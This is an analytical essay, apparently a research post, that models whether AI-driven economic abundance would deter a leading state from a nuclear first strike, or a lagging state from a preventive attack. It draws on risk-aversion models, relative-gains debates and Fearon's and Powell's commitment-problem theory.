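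With γ at 1.5, a leader should demand an 83 per cent chance of success before striking today, and 99.6 per cent after thousandfold growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a study of how households might use financial markets to protect themselves from an AI boom, uses a baseline γ of 4. At that level, a leader should demand a 99.3 per cent chance of success even before any growth. Fear of retaliation would then be enough to deter a strike, and abundance would add almost nothing. Abundance makes the most difference to leaders who are cautious, but not so cautious that they would refuse to strike anyway.

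Nobody has observed how people value an income a thousand times larger than is typical today, and extending these curves that far gives strange results. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a person with $40 million a year to spend would value an extra year of life at about $280 billion. With logarithmic value, the figure is about $500 million. The larger figure makes sense only if extra money hardly matters to that person, as satiable preferences would imply. The confident figures in the last column of the table depend on this assumption, which is a large one to draw from estimates based on present incomes.

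### Rebuilding after retaliation

The calculation so far also assumes that a failed strike leaves the leader with a tenth of *today's* output, whatever happens to the world economy afterwards. But the technology that made everyone rich might help a devastated country to rebuild. If its surviving AI systems and robots eventually restored it to a tenth of the new, larger total, growth would multiply output by the same factor in peace, victory and defeat. The required probability would then stay the same whether the economy had grown tenfold or a thousandfold: 73 per cent with logarithmic value, 90 per cent with γ at 2 and 50 per cent with linear value.

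This is the most damaging objection to the arithmetic, because it implies that greater wealth would not change the odds a state should accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general point in a footnote. If a catastrophe would destroy a fixed proportion of consumption, people would give up the same fraction to avoid it whether they are rich or poor.

A partial recovery would weaken the argument less. With logarithmic value, a leader that could expect to rebuild to a hundredth of the larger total should demand an 87 per cent chance of success before striking. If it could only get back to today's combined output in a world a thousand times richer, it should demand 91 per cent. The required odds depend on how far the leader would fall behind permanently. If its economy doubled every year and nothing stood in the way, it would take about 12 years to grow from a tenth of today's output to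 the share it would have had in peace. By then, however, other countries might have taken much of the available energy and materials, and they might not let a state that had just started a nuclear war rebuild its robot factories.

Past wars provide some evidence that recovery can be fast. Blattman and Miguel (2009) review research on civil wars in *Civil War* and report that population and physical capital can recover rapidly, but that damage to education, nutrition and health often lasts longer. They consider the evidence weakest on institutions, technology and culture, which may determine whether a country recovers at all. If robots did most of the work, losing skilled people would limit production less. But a nuclear attack could destroy power stations and chip factories on a scale that few civil wars have approached, so civil wars are only a limited guide to recovery from one.

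The idea that wealth deters fighting has the same problem in research on civil war. Poor countries have more civil wars, and a common explanation is that their people have little to lose by fighting. *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) shows in a formal model that this explanation fails, because fighters in a poor country give up less income but also have less to seize if they win. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, which summarizes the same research, calls the standard models "income-neutral" for this reason. Similarly, the required probability in the linear column of the table hardly changes as the world gets richer.

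Civil wars tend to follow bad economic shocks because a temporary slump reduces what fighters give up now but leaves the long-run value of victory much as it was. For Drexler's argument to hold, the losses from fighting must instead grow faster than the value of victory. Growth alone can't guarantee this. Either wealth has to lose value quickly enough, or a failed attack has to destroy things that growth would not replace. Blattman and Miguel add that in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, expecting future growth makes war less likely today, which favours Drexler. But rebels mostly give up wages when they fight, whereas a nuclear attack could be over in hours, so a leader's losses from launching one would come almost entirely from retaliation.

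The source of the wealth also matters. Blattman and Miguel describe a 2004 model by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in which a boom in labor-intensive industries reduces conflict by raising wages, but a boom in capital-intensive industries makes conflict more likely because controlling the state becomes more valuable while wages stay the same. Output from AI and robots would be about as capital-intensive as an economy can get. However, the model concerns rebels trying to take over a government, who might capture an oilfield intact. A state that had just launched a nuclear attack on a rival would probably find less to capture.

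A better answer to the objection is that rebuilding an economy doesn't bring back the dead. Jones's model can include these losses because it gives death a value of zero. Suppose retaliation killed a quarter of the leader's population, and the survivors rebuilt until each had a fifth of what peace would have brought. With logarithmic value, the required probability would be 82 per cent today and 88 per cent after thousandfold growth. With γ at 2, it would rise from 91 per cent to 99.97 per cent. Even complete freedom to rebuild would do little to make a strike attractive to a leader with γ at 2, because more wealth would be worth almost nothing to the survivors and the dead would have lost good lives. Abundance would still somewhat restrain a leader with logarithmic value, but much less than the first table suggests.

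### Governments and households

These values of γ describe households, or an imaginary planner who adds up everyone's welfare. A government may accept more risk than the people it governs. One standard explanation for war, according to Blattman and Miguel, is that rational leaders may not bear its full cost. A president with a deep bunker might survive a retaliation that killed millions of voters, and might expect to be remembered for ending the Chinese nuclear threat. The same president could also lose office or be killed, so self-interest doesn't always favour a first strike. But it may lead a president to weigh things that have little to do with the country's consumption.

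The benefits of abundance may not reach the households whose caution the models assume. In *Hedging the Singularity*, a household that receives no government transfers loses a quarter of its consumption in the baseline AI boom and half in a larger one, even though total output rises. A government acting on behalf of such households would have less to protect by keeping the peace than Q suggests, unless it first shared the wealth at home.

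Governments' spending on safety also fits poorly with the models. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, summarises later work in which Jones estimates that it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP each year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. For the United States, that is hundreds of billions of dollars. The philosopher Toby Ord put the world's spending specifically on reducing existential risk at around $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, partly because it omits the consumption that people forgo when regulations block dangerous activities. Even a figure a hundred times larger would be far below what Jones recommends. Governments don't yet behave much like his cautious household, though they may not have caught up with a new danger.

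A government also has reasons to be more careful than any of its citizens. Jones's planner considers the certain death of a tenth of the population as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones notes that many people think the second is worse. A government that agreed with them, or that gave more weight to future generations, would demand better odds before risking a nuclear war that might end its country.

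Fear of conquest is harder to fit into the formula. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter objected that a state may spend heavily on war and dangerous technology because it fears being conquered, "no matter how high consumption levels are". A household usually can't protect its income by disarming its neighbours, but a state might think it can. A leader with that fear would value the formula's peaceful half much less, however large the economy became.

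## The case that dominance could still be worth the risk

A state that fears conquest may want wealth mainly for the security it buys, and that security depends on how strong the state is relative to its rivals. A country that doubles its missiles is no safer if its rival triples its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states have no world government to protect them, so they try to preserve their relative power whether or not they want to dominate anyone.

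Thousandfold growth doesn't remove that fear. If one state took 90 per cent of the larger total, the other would be 200 times richer than today, but it would face a neighbour nine times as rich that could turn any part of its wealth into weapons.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists argued about this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco, a realist, held that a state in any deal wants above all to stop others from gaining on it, so it might turn down an agreement that would make both sides richer. Duncan Snidal built a model in which this worry is strong between two states but fades as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses to deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. In Robert Powell's model, states care about who gains more when a rival could use its gains to attack them.

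Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered each other in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had overlooked other reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result didn't depend on the disputed assumptions.

Powell's idea is the most useful for a president with a lead in AI. In his model, cooperation breaks down when states would lose little by fighting and becomes possible again when they would lose a lot. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws on Powell to argue that both camps in the debate over absolute and relative gains mistook an effect for a cause, because how much a state worries about relative gains depends on how much danger it is in.

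Two states with a secure second-strike capability can therefore tolerate each other's growth. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. When both sides have nuclear weapons, he said, the outcome depends less on which is richer than on which will run the greater risk. But if AI let the leading state disarm its rival, it would have less to lose by fighting, and which state was gaining more would matter again just as a strike became feasible.

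Snidal's point about the number of states applies only partly. The United States and China are so far ahead in AI that their rivalry looks like the two-state case, but other countries would remain after a war. Suppose a failed strike left America with a tenth of the two countries' current combined output and China with a twentieth. America's share of their combined output would rise from half to two-thirds, so a president who compared America only with China would have to call the strike a success, even though America would have collapsed relative to India or Europe.

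Miller also argues that anything worth fighting over is zero-sum, because one side can have more of it only if the other has less, and that the benefits of cooperation come later. This counts against Drexler because a larger economy is one of those later benefits, and rivals would still have to divide control over a disputed border or the most powerful AI systems.

A leader that cared only about its share of the world total would make the same choices as the leader with linear values in the earlier table, so growth would barely change the odds it should accept.

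### Winning once

A long rivalry usually gives states a reason to cooperate. Miller illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. But this assumes that both players survive to the next round, and Miller points out that the game changes if one side can eliminate the other.

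The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in 2000 that a longer future can make fighting *more* attractive. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version of the model. Two equal states compete for a prize in every period. They can split it, but they can't make a binding agreement to disarm, so both have to keep paying for weapons. A war destroys part of that period's prize and permanently removes the loser. The winner takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs weapons.

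In a single period, splitting is better because war only wastes part of the prize. Over many periods, the savings on weapons add up. Let E be what the two states together spend on weapons each period, D the value that a war would destroy, and p the chance after each period that the rivalry continues. Settling is better only if:

pE / (1 − p) ≤ D

The left side is the expected future cost of staying armed, and the right side is the damage from fighting once. As p approaches 1, the left side grows without limit. Powell (2006) similarly compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat.

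McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs competed for 100 points a round, and each student paid 30 points to stay armed. They could split the prize, or either student could force a random draw that destroyed 30 points. The winner got all 100 points in every later round and no longer paid to stay armed. With no chance of another round, splitting gave each student 20 points and the draw gave an average of 5. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, each student could expect a total of 80 points from splitting and 155 from the draw.

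Students chose the draw over settling 27 per cent of the time when there was no chance of continuing, 63 per cent when the chance was one in two, and 66 per cent when it was three in four. Either student could force the draw, so only 8 per cent of pairs settled when the chance was three in four. In Tingley's experiments, where bargaining strength changed over time, a longer future also led to more costly breakdowns.

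People will evidently gamble on a permanent victory when the average payoff favours it. But a student whose draw failed lost 30 points, worth at most 75 cents, and no one's family was at risk. The model also treats every unit of the prize as equally valuable. If half the prize would meet most of a state's wants, an even chance of losing everything would be a terrible bet.

Abundance could make fighting more or less attractive. If the prize in the experiment grew a thousandfold and the cost of arms stayed the same, fighting would be worthwhile only if the students expected about 500 rounds, compared with one and a half before. But military spending usually grows with the economy. McBride and Skaperdas put the average in 2007 at about 2.5 per cent of GDP. In a world a thousand times richer, that share would equal 25 times today's entire output every year. A leader who valued every unit of output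 equally might therefore prefer to fight early, while there was less to destroy.

That reasoning fails if each addition to wealth matters less than the last. People a thousand times richer than today would hardly notice the missing 2.5 per cent, whereas those who died in an early war would see none of the new wealth. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same experiment, also objects that cooperation becomes more likely if war does more damage when both sides are heavily armed. This fits nuclear weapons well, because a failed strike is more destructive when the rival has spent its new wealth on a larger arsenal.

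### A lasting monopoly on power

Some writers think AI could bring a victory as permanent as the one in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly", in which one state overturns the nuclear balance and subjects its rivals to its will. AI surveillance might then help keep a totalitarian regime in power indefinitely. They contrast strategic monopoly with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries with cyberweapons or advanced drones but leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

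Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). Goldstein and Salib aren't sure this would work. They think that if it did, the only remaining nuclear power could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world.

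A leader with no wish for tribute might still want a monopoly for safety, because one successful strike could end a risk of war that recurs every year. Suppose it would end a 1 per cent annual risk of ruinous war. Without a strike, peace then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If the leader has logarithmic values and judges the choice by the country's position at the end of those 50 years, the probability of success needed to justify a strike after thousandfold growth falls from 94 to 57 per cent. For a leader looking 100 years ahead, it falls to 34 per cent. On these assumptions, a leader who cares about future generations has more reason to strike than one who cares only about the next election.

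The result depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, a leader looking 50 years ahead should still demand an 89 per cent chance of success. Plenty of danger might also remain after a victory, from other nuclear powers, a revolt or the AI itself. If a successful strike only halved the 1 per cent risk, the leader would need a 73 per cent chance of success.

A leading state would also have trouble knowing whether its advantage was real. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, leads in the contest between hiding weapons and finding them will probably be fleeting and hard to assess at the time. Goldstein and Salib write that threatened states could respond by letting more people order a launch, building systems that retaliate automatically, or threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences would be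 useless against such a stockpile because its weapons would never leave the ground.

A strike would also add less to the leader's power than the word "monopoly" suggests. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AI superpower could win proxy wars even if nuclear deterrence survives. It could therefore get much of what it wanted abroad without attacking its rival, which would leave it less reason to risk a strike for the rest.

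### Wants that wealth doesn't satisfy

Some goals always benefit from more resources. A government might want as many people as possible to live under its religion or political system, and twice the resources could support twice as many people. Such a government could find a use for all the energy the Sun gives off, which is about two billion times as much as reaches Earth.

A leader of this kind has linear values, so even growth on that scale would leave the required probability of success at about 56 per cent. The share it expects in peace affects that probability much more. If it expected 70 per cent of the total instead of half, it should demand a 78 per cent chance of success. If its rival mainly wanted safety and comfort on Earth, the rival could give up 90 per cent of everything, most of it in space, and lose little that it values, and the leader would get as much from peace as from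 victory. Two states with opposed and equally unlimited goals would find a deal much harder to reach.

A larger economy can't give everyone more prestige or more power over others. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, suggests that many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might reject a deal that gave them only material benefits. It also suggests that rapid and unsettling change could strengthen national pride. Leaders would then need an agreement that protected their country's dignity as well as its people's welfare.

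In the formula, the required probability of success depends on where a leader ranks peace on a scale from a failed strike to a successful one. A leader who found coexistence humiliating might place peace only 60 per cent of the way up, and would then strike if the chance of success were higher than 60 per cent. Growth would make no difference unless it also made coexistence less humiliating. But peaceful achievement can also bring prestige, and a ruler who wants the admiration of later generations should hesitate before killing millions of people.

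### Leaders who would escape the losses

A leader with a deep enough bunker might escape much of the harm from a failed strike. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. If a leader with logarithmic values expected to keep half of their peacetime fortune after a failed strike, the strike would need only a 54 per cent chance of success to be worth the risk, however rich the country had become.

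AI could make this problem worse by reducing leaders' need for other people's support. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that dictators might hope to hold absolute power without human supporters, and that even elected leaders might come to think their future no longer depended on voters. Nuclear war would normally be very unpopular, but this would matter less to a ruler who could rely on machines instead of soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

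Abundance does give leaders more to lose personally. A president who could expect another century of healthy life in the richest country in history might not want to spend it in a bunker after a nuclear war. Even there, generals who had lost their families could turn on the president. These dangers are reasons for caution if a leader expects some risk of failure, but they would matter little to one who is sure of winning.

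### Sensors, interceptors and submarines

The wealth that gives a state more to lose can also pay for better means of attack. The missile defence that Winter-Levy described would cost about $175 billion a year. An economy a hundred times larger could buy a hundred such systems for the share of output that one would take today. It could also fill the sea with sensors to try to create what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "transparent ocean", where submarines cannot hide.

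These purchases would raise the actual chance of success without changing the required chance, so abundance restrains a leader only if the required chance rises faster than the actual one. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines and the attacker has to sink them all. With logarithmic values, the attacker should demand a 73 per cent chance of success today, so it can miss each submarine no more than about one time in 33. After thousandfold growth, it should demand 94 per cent, or one miss in 150. A country a thousand times richer might well manage that. With γ at 2, the acceptable rate of misses falls from one in 95 today to about one in 110,000 after the same growth, and that may be impossible to achieve at any price.

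This calculation overstates the attacker's chances by assuming that each miss would be independent. A decoy that fooled the whole sensor network could save every submarine at once, and buying more of the same sensors wouldn't help. The rival would also have money to build more submarines. If it built ten more, the attacker's chance of sinking them all would fall from 94 to 87 per cent.

Many defensive measures are cheap even without abundance. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks. A perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country. The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI could help the defender, for example by running underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

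Winter-Levy thinks rivals would notice a vast network of sensors or interceptors under construction and have time to respond. They might not notice a state using better AI to analyse intelligence it already had. That state's chance of a successful first strike could therefore jump before its rivals adapted, and before much of the new wealth from AI arrived.

### Two cities or twenty

A leader who doubts that the navy could sink every submarine may still favour a strike if few weapons would get through. Suppose military advisers give a 60 per cent chance of destroying every enemy weapon, a 38 per cent chance of losing two cities and a 2 per cent chance of national ruin. Someone who considers any nuclear retaliation a disaster will put the chance of success at 60 per cent, while a supporter of damage limitation may count losing two cities as a success and put it at 98 per cent.

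Supporters reject the all-or-nothing view because losing two cities would kill millions fewer people than losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy, gave the example of a state that could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 weapons. She thought that risking retaliation from the remaining five would be a very different decision from risking it from all 300. Academic critics reply that threatening a rival's ability to retaliate is itself dangerous and destabilising.

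Damage limitation could also help a leader coerce a rival without attacking. Winter-Levy said the leader's threats to escalate become more credible if the rival believes the leader could limit their own country's losses. After thousandfold growth, a leader with logarithmic values should be willing to threaten war for 90 per cent of the total if the chance of ruin is below 6.5 per cent. A threat could stay below that limit more easily than a strike, because the rival might give in. But a state that believes its survival is at stake may accept greater risks than one that only wants a larger share.

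How much damage is acceptable is a political question, as Winter-Levy says. Jones's value of life gives a rough idea of how abundance might affect the answer. Suppose victory would make each surviving American 1.8 times as rich as in peace. With logarithmic values, a planner who counted only American lives should accept the deaths of up to 9 per cent of the population today, but only 4 per cent after thousandfold growth. If γ is 2 instead, the limit falls from 7 per cent today to about 0.006 per cent after the same growth, or some 20,000 people, which is far fewer than one warhead could kill in a large city.

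These figures are grotesque, partly because they don't count the people the strike would kill in China. But they show that abundance weakens the argument for damage limitation. As people grow richer, the extra wealth from victory becomes less valuable and the lives lost in even two cities become more so.

### How each reason changes the odds

The table gives the required probability of success for each reason, using the same shares as before. Values are logarithmic except in the rows on shares, boundless goals and prestige.

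| Reason to strike | Today | After thousandfold growth | Effect of abundance on this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wealth | 73% | 94% | Weakens it |
| A larger share of world power, or goals that scale with resources | 50% | 56% | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Ending a 1% yearly risk of war, judged by the outcome after 50 years | 44% | 57% | Weakens it somewhat |
| Prestige, if peace lies 60% of the way from failure to victory | 60% | 60% | Leaves it unchanged |
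| Private gain, if the leader would keep half a peacetime fortune | 54% | 54% | Leaves it unchanged, but AI may remove checks on the leader |
| Better means of attack | 73% | 94% | Strengthens it by raising the actual chance of success |
| Damage limitation | 73%, counting some losses as success | 94%, counting fewer losses as success | Weakens it |

Several of these reasons could move the same leader. A leader who valued only their share of world power, and also wanted to end a 1 per cent yearly risk of war, should strike if the chance of success were above 34 per cent, even in a world a thousand times richer. Further growth would barely change that threshold. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would raise the threshold to 53 per cent, and also offering the leader 70 per cent of the total would raise it to 74 per cent.

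## Why the state falling behind might attack first

A president who decided against striking China could still end up in a nuclear war, because China might attack while it still had the means to. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that China would strike because it expected to be weaker later. The promise of a share in the new wealth would give China a reason to wait only if it trusted the promise.

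### Why a good deal can fail

War destroys things, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one. The first is that leaders exaggerate their strength and resolve in order to get better terms, so each side may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets.

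*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple model of why a declining state might attack first. Suppose China and the United States would each have an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy a fifth of whatever they were fighting over. Fighting is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each, so both would rather split it equally. But suppose AI is about to raise America's chance of winning to 90 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 72 per cent to America, so it could demand at least that much, leaving China with at most 28 per cent. China would accept a permanent equal split, but because it can't hold America to one, it does better by fighting now for 40 per cent.

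Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects its rival to attack later, as people often assume. Iraq was never going to invade America, for example, but on Fearon's account the United States fought it over Kuwait in 1991 to stop it from gaining a hold over the world's oil. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

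Let Δ be the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning, and d the fraction of the total that a war would destroy. In Powell's model, patient states will fight if:

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. If the war destroyed more than about 29 per cent of the total, China would do better to wait. If it destroyed half or more, no shift in power could justify a preventive attack, because even a leader certain of victory would gain at most half by fighting and should accept a settlement worth that much.

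A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what two countries were fighting over, which seems to favour peace, but the model assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If the leading state could later disarm its rival with almost no destruction, it could take everything, and the rival would have nothing to bargain with. Suppose China were behind and had a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today that would destroy 80 per cent of what was at stake. Fighting would be worth only 6 per cent of that to China (30 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent), but waiting might be worth nothing. A state in that position might accept terrible odds, as Japan arguably did in 1941.

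Abundance does a lot to discourage a first strike if the state falling behind can count on keeping even a modest share. After thousandfold growth, 28 per cent of the total would make China 560 times as rich as it is today in the example, and few leaders would risk a nuclear war to get 40 per cent instead. Abundance helps much less if the leading state could later take all of that share away.

The speed of the shift in power matters too, because a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival. Suppose China values each year 5 per cent less than the one before. If the shift in the first example took about three and a half years, America could just about persuade China not to attack by letting it have everything in dispute until the shift was complete. Rapid growth makes compensation harder. If the economy is about to grow a thousandfold, everything America could hand over today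 is worth little compared with what it could withhold later.

### What rapid AI progress would change

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's reasons for war to a period in which AI automates scientific research. A leading state far enough ahead could break its promises without fear of punishment. A laggard that saw this coming might decide war was its best remaining option. It might even attack before the leading state had any new weapon, because once the weapon worked, it would be too late.

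Faster progress would also give states more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state that had fallen behind might wrongly believe its rival was about to gain an insurmountable lead. A state with a real advantage might be unable to prove it without helping its rivals counter it. Leaders would make these judgements under stress, with no similar experience to guide them. The essay concludes that some situations might have no workable peaceful outcome, but that it is probably easier to help leaders find a peaceful outcome where one exists.

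Delaney thinks secrecy and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems matter more. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China expected that, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these guesses imply a 42 per cent chance of such action. The chance of a nuclear attack must be much lower, since China could start with cyberattacks or sabotage and would have good reason to fear escalation. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

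Drexler suggests that a state losing the race might begin a nuclear attack with high-altitude explosions instead of destroying cities. The explosions could disable data centres without directly harming anyone, but the attacker would be gambling that its victim would respond in the same way and not with something worse.

### Subordination and destruction

How much risk a state that is falling behind would take depends on how bad it expects life under the leader to be. In *The nuclear fallacy*, a 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the finance academic David Tan argues that states regard defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan is explaining why states would rush to deploy unsafe AI, but his reasoning could also apply to a preventive attack, because the threat of destruction gives a state little reason to hold back if it expects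 to lose everything by waiting.

Tan sets out a formal model of the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states can each deploy an AI system that has a probability π of being safe. If it is safe, the two states divide a prize V, with a share S going to the state that didn't deploy. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. Deployment costs I, so the expected payoffs are:

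- **State that deploys:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Other state:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whichever state deploys, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between deploying and letting its rival deploy. Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, the winner takes the whole prize, deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by 100. Each state would rather deploy than let its rival do so if the prize is worth more than 2, but deploying is better than having no AI at all only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If a catastrophe lowered payoffs by 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 1,002 and the lower limit would still be 2.

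In the equations, however, defeat is less bad than destruction. A state gets zero if its rival deploys a safe system and -100 if there is a catastrophe. The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway and create the same danger. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike normally survives, so with the same numbers the prize from a first strike would have to exceed 102 to be worthwhile. Deterrence would fail in the way Tan describes only if the lagging state expected ruin whether it attacked or not.

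Sharing the prize would also end the rush to deploy in Tan's model, but with these numbers the other state would need a guaranteed share of 49.5 per cent. The share is so high because Tan's states value every unit of the prize equally. A laggard that valued each additional unit less than the last, as Drexler assumes, might accept far less.

The claim that subordination is as bad as destruction is hard to accept as a general rule, partly because leaders have little idea what losing an AI race would mean, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Delaney would count China as disempowered if the Communist Party lost power, or if the country merely stopped being a great power. Most Chinese people could survive either outcome, whereas a nuclear war would kill many of them. Japan and West Germany spent years under foreign occupation after 1945 and then prospered. But their occupiers wanted allies against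 the Soviet Union, and a state with a permanent monopoly on power might not need any. The officials who would decide whether to attack might also expect to lose their positions or their lives in a defeat that most citizens would survive.

Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a nuclear-armed laggard might be able to keep its independence without attacking anyone. Like Winter-Levy, he uses North Korea as an example. America and South Korea have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Two equally rich states would end up that far apart if the leader's economy grew a thousandfold and the laggard's didn't grow at all.

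Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid richer opponents.

North Korea is a somewhat favourable example, because it can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. Its nuclear weapons would also stop protecting it if an enemy could reliably destroy them, which is what a state falling behind in AI would fear. Fearon thinks a determined state could prevent this in many ways, such as using decoys, smuggling bombs, or keeping submarines in a large lake, where enemy navies can't reach them. Some of these measures would be dangerous, but a state that is behind would usually run less risk by protecting its weapons than by using them.

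Weapons that can survive a first strike also ease the commitment problem. In Fearon's 1995 model, a declining state that could guarantee it would fight later rather than give in would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack early. A state that is falling behind but has such weapons comes close to having that guarantee.

But its leaders would have to believe their weapons were secure. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

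### How much the laggard has to trust the leader

A simple example shows how these judgements combine. Suppose today's situation is worth 0 to the laggard, and the leader promises it a share of the new wealth. If the leader keeps its word, that share is worth 95, the value Drexler gives to cooperation. If the leader breaks its word, the laggard ends up subordinate, which is worth −100, the same as destruction. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of restoring today's situation and otherwise ends in destruction, so on average it is worth −70.

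Let K be the value of a kept promise, B the value of a broken one and A the value of attacking. Waiting is better if the laggard thinks the chance that the leader will keep its promise is at least:

(A − B) / (K − B)

With these numbers, that is 30/195, or about 15 per cent. Even a very suspicious laggard might trust the leader that much. If the share were worth only 10, the figure would rise to 30/110, or about 27 per cent. The share might be worth that little if the offer was small, or if the laggard saw only about a one in ten chance that abundance would arrive.

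The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the lowest level of trust at which the laggard should wait.

| Assumption | Share worth 95 | Share worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 27% |
| Attack has a 10% chance of success | 5% | 9% |
| Attack has a 50% chance of success | 26% | 45% |
| Attack has a 90% chance of success | 46% | 82% |
| Successful attack only delays the leader, and is worth −50 | 8% | 14% |
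| Failed attack is worth −50 | 33% | 59% |
| Subordination is worth −70 | 0% | 0% |
| Subordination is worth −200 | 44% | 62% |

Abundance reduces the trust needed to prevent a first strike, but only to a limited extent. If the leader promised only to leave the laggard as it is today, the laggard would need to believe there was at least a 30 per cent chance of the leader keeping its word. Offering the laggard a share worth 95 would roughly halve that threshold, and even a share worth 100 would leave it at 15 per cent. A laggard that put the chance at 5 per cent should attack whichever of these promises it received.

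How bad the laggard expects subordination to be can matter more than the size of its share. Suppose it sees an even chance that life under the leader would be as bad as destruction (−100) or much less bad (−20). Subordination is then worth −60 on average, which is better than attacking, so the laggard should wait even if it is certain that the leader will break its promise. But a government that thought subordination twice as bad as destruction would need to see at least a 44 per cent chance that the leader would keep its promise before it chose to wait, even if it was offered enormous wealth.

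Lower-risk ways to attack make waiting less attractive. If a failed attack on data centres would provoke only limited retaliation, the laggard has less to lose by trying. The leader could threaten harsher retaliation, but its rival might not believe the leader would risk a nuclear war over data centres.

The example also assumes that the leader will certainly gain the power to subordinate the laggard. Suppose the chance is only 60 per cent, and the laggard would otherwise stay as it is today. Then even a laggard that expects the leader to break every promise should value waiting at −60 and attacking at −70. It should attack only if it puts the chance above 70 per cent. If Fearon is right about how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear state, a well-informed laggard should put the chance much lower than that.

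### When fear arrives before wealth

A share worth 95 will do little to reassure the state that is behind if it has to decide whether to attack long before the wealth arrives. Drexler's expected order of AI capabilities suggests that it might have to, because large-scale defences come last. Those defences depend on secure software, reliable inspections and a huge expansion of manufacturing, which takes longer because factories are harder to develop than software. Drexler thinks rapid progress could shorten the whole sequence but doesn't expect it to change the order.

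By contrast, AI that could find hidden missile launchers in intelligence already collected would need no new factories. Secure software would help protect the lagging state's command networks, but it wouldn't hide the launchers.

Suppose the world economy doubles every year, and the laggard expects to lose its ability to retaliate after two years. The economy would then be only four times as large as today, and thousandfold growth would still be eight years away. The laggard would have to give up its last chance to attack before receiving more than a tiny part of what the leader had promised. A slower military shift or an earlier economic boom would make waiting easier, since the laggard could see whether the leader was sharing while it could still attack.

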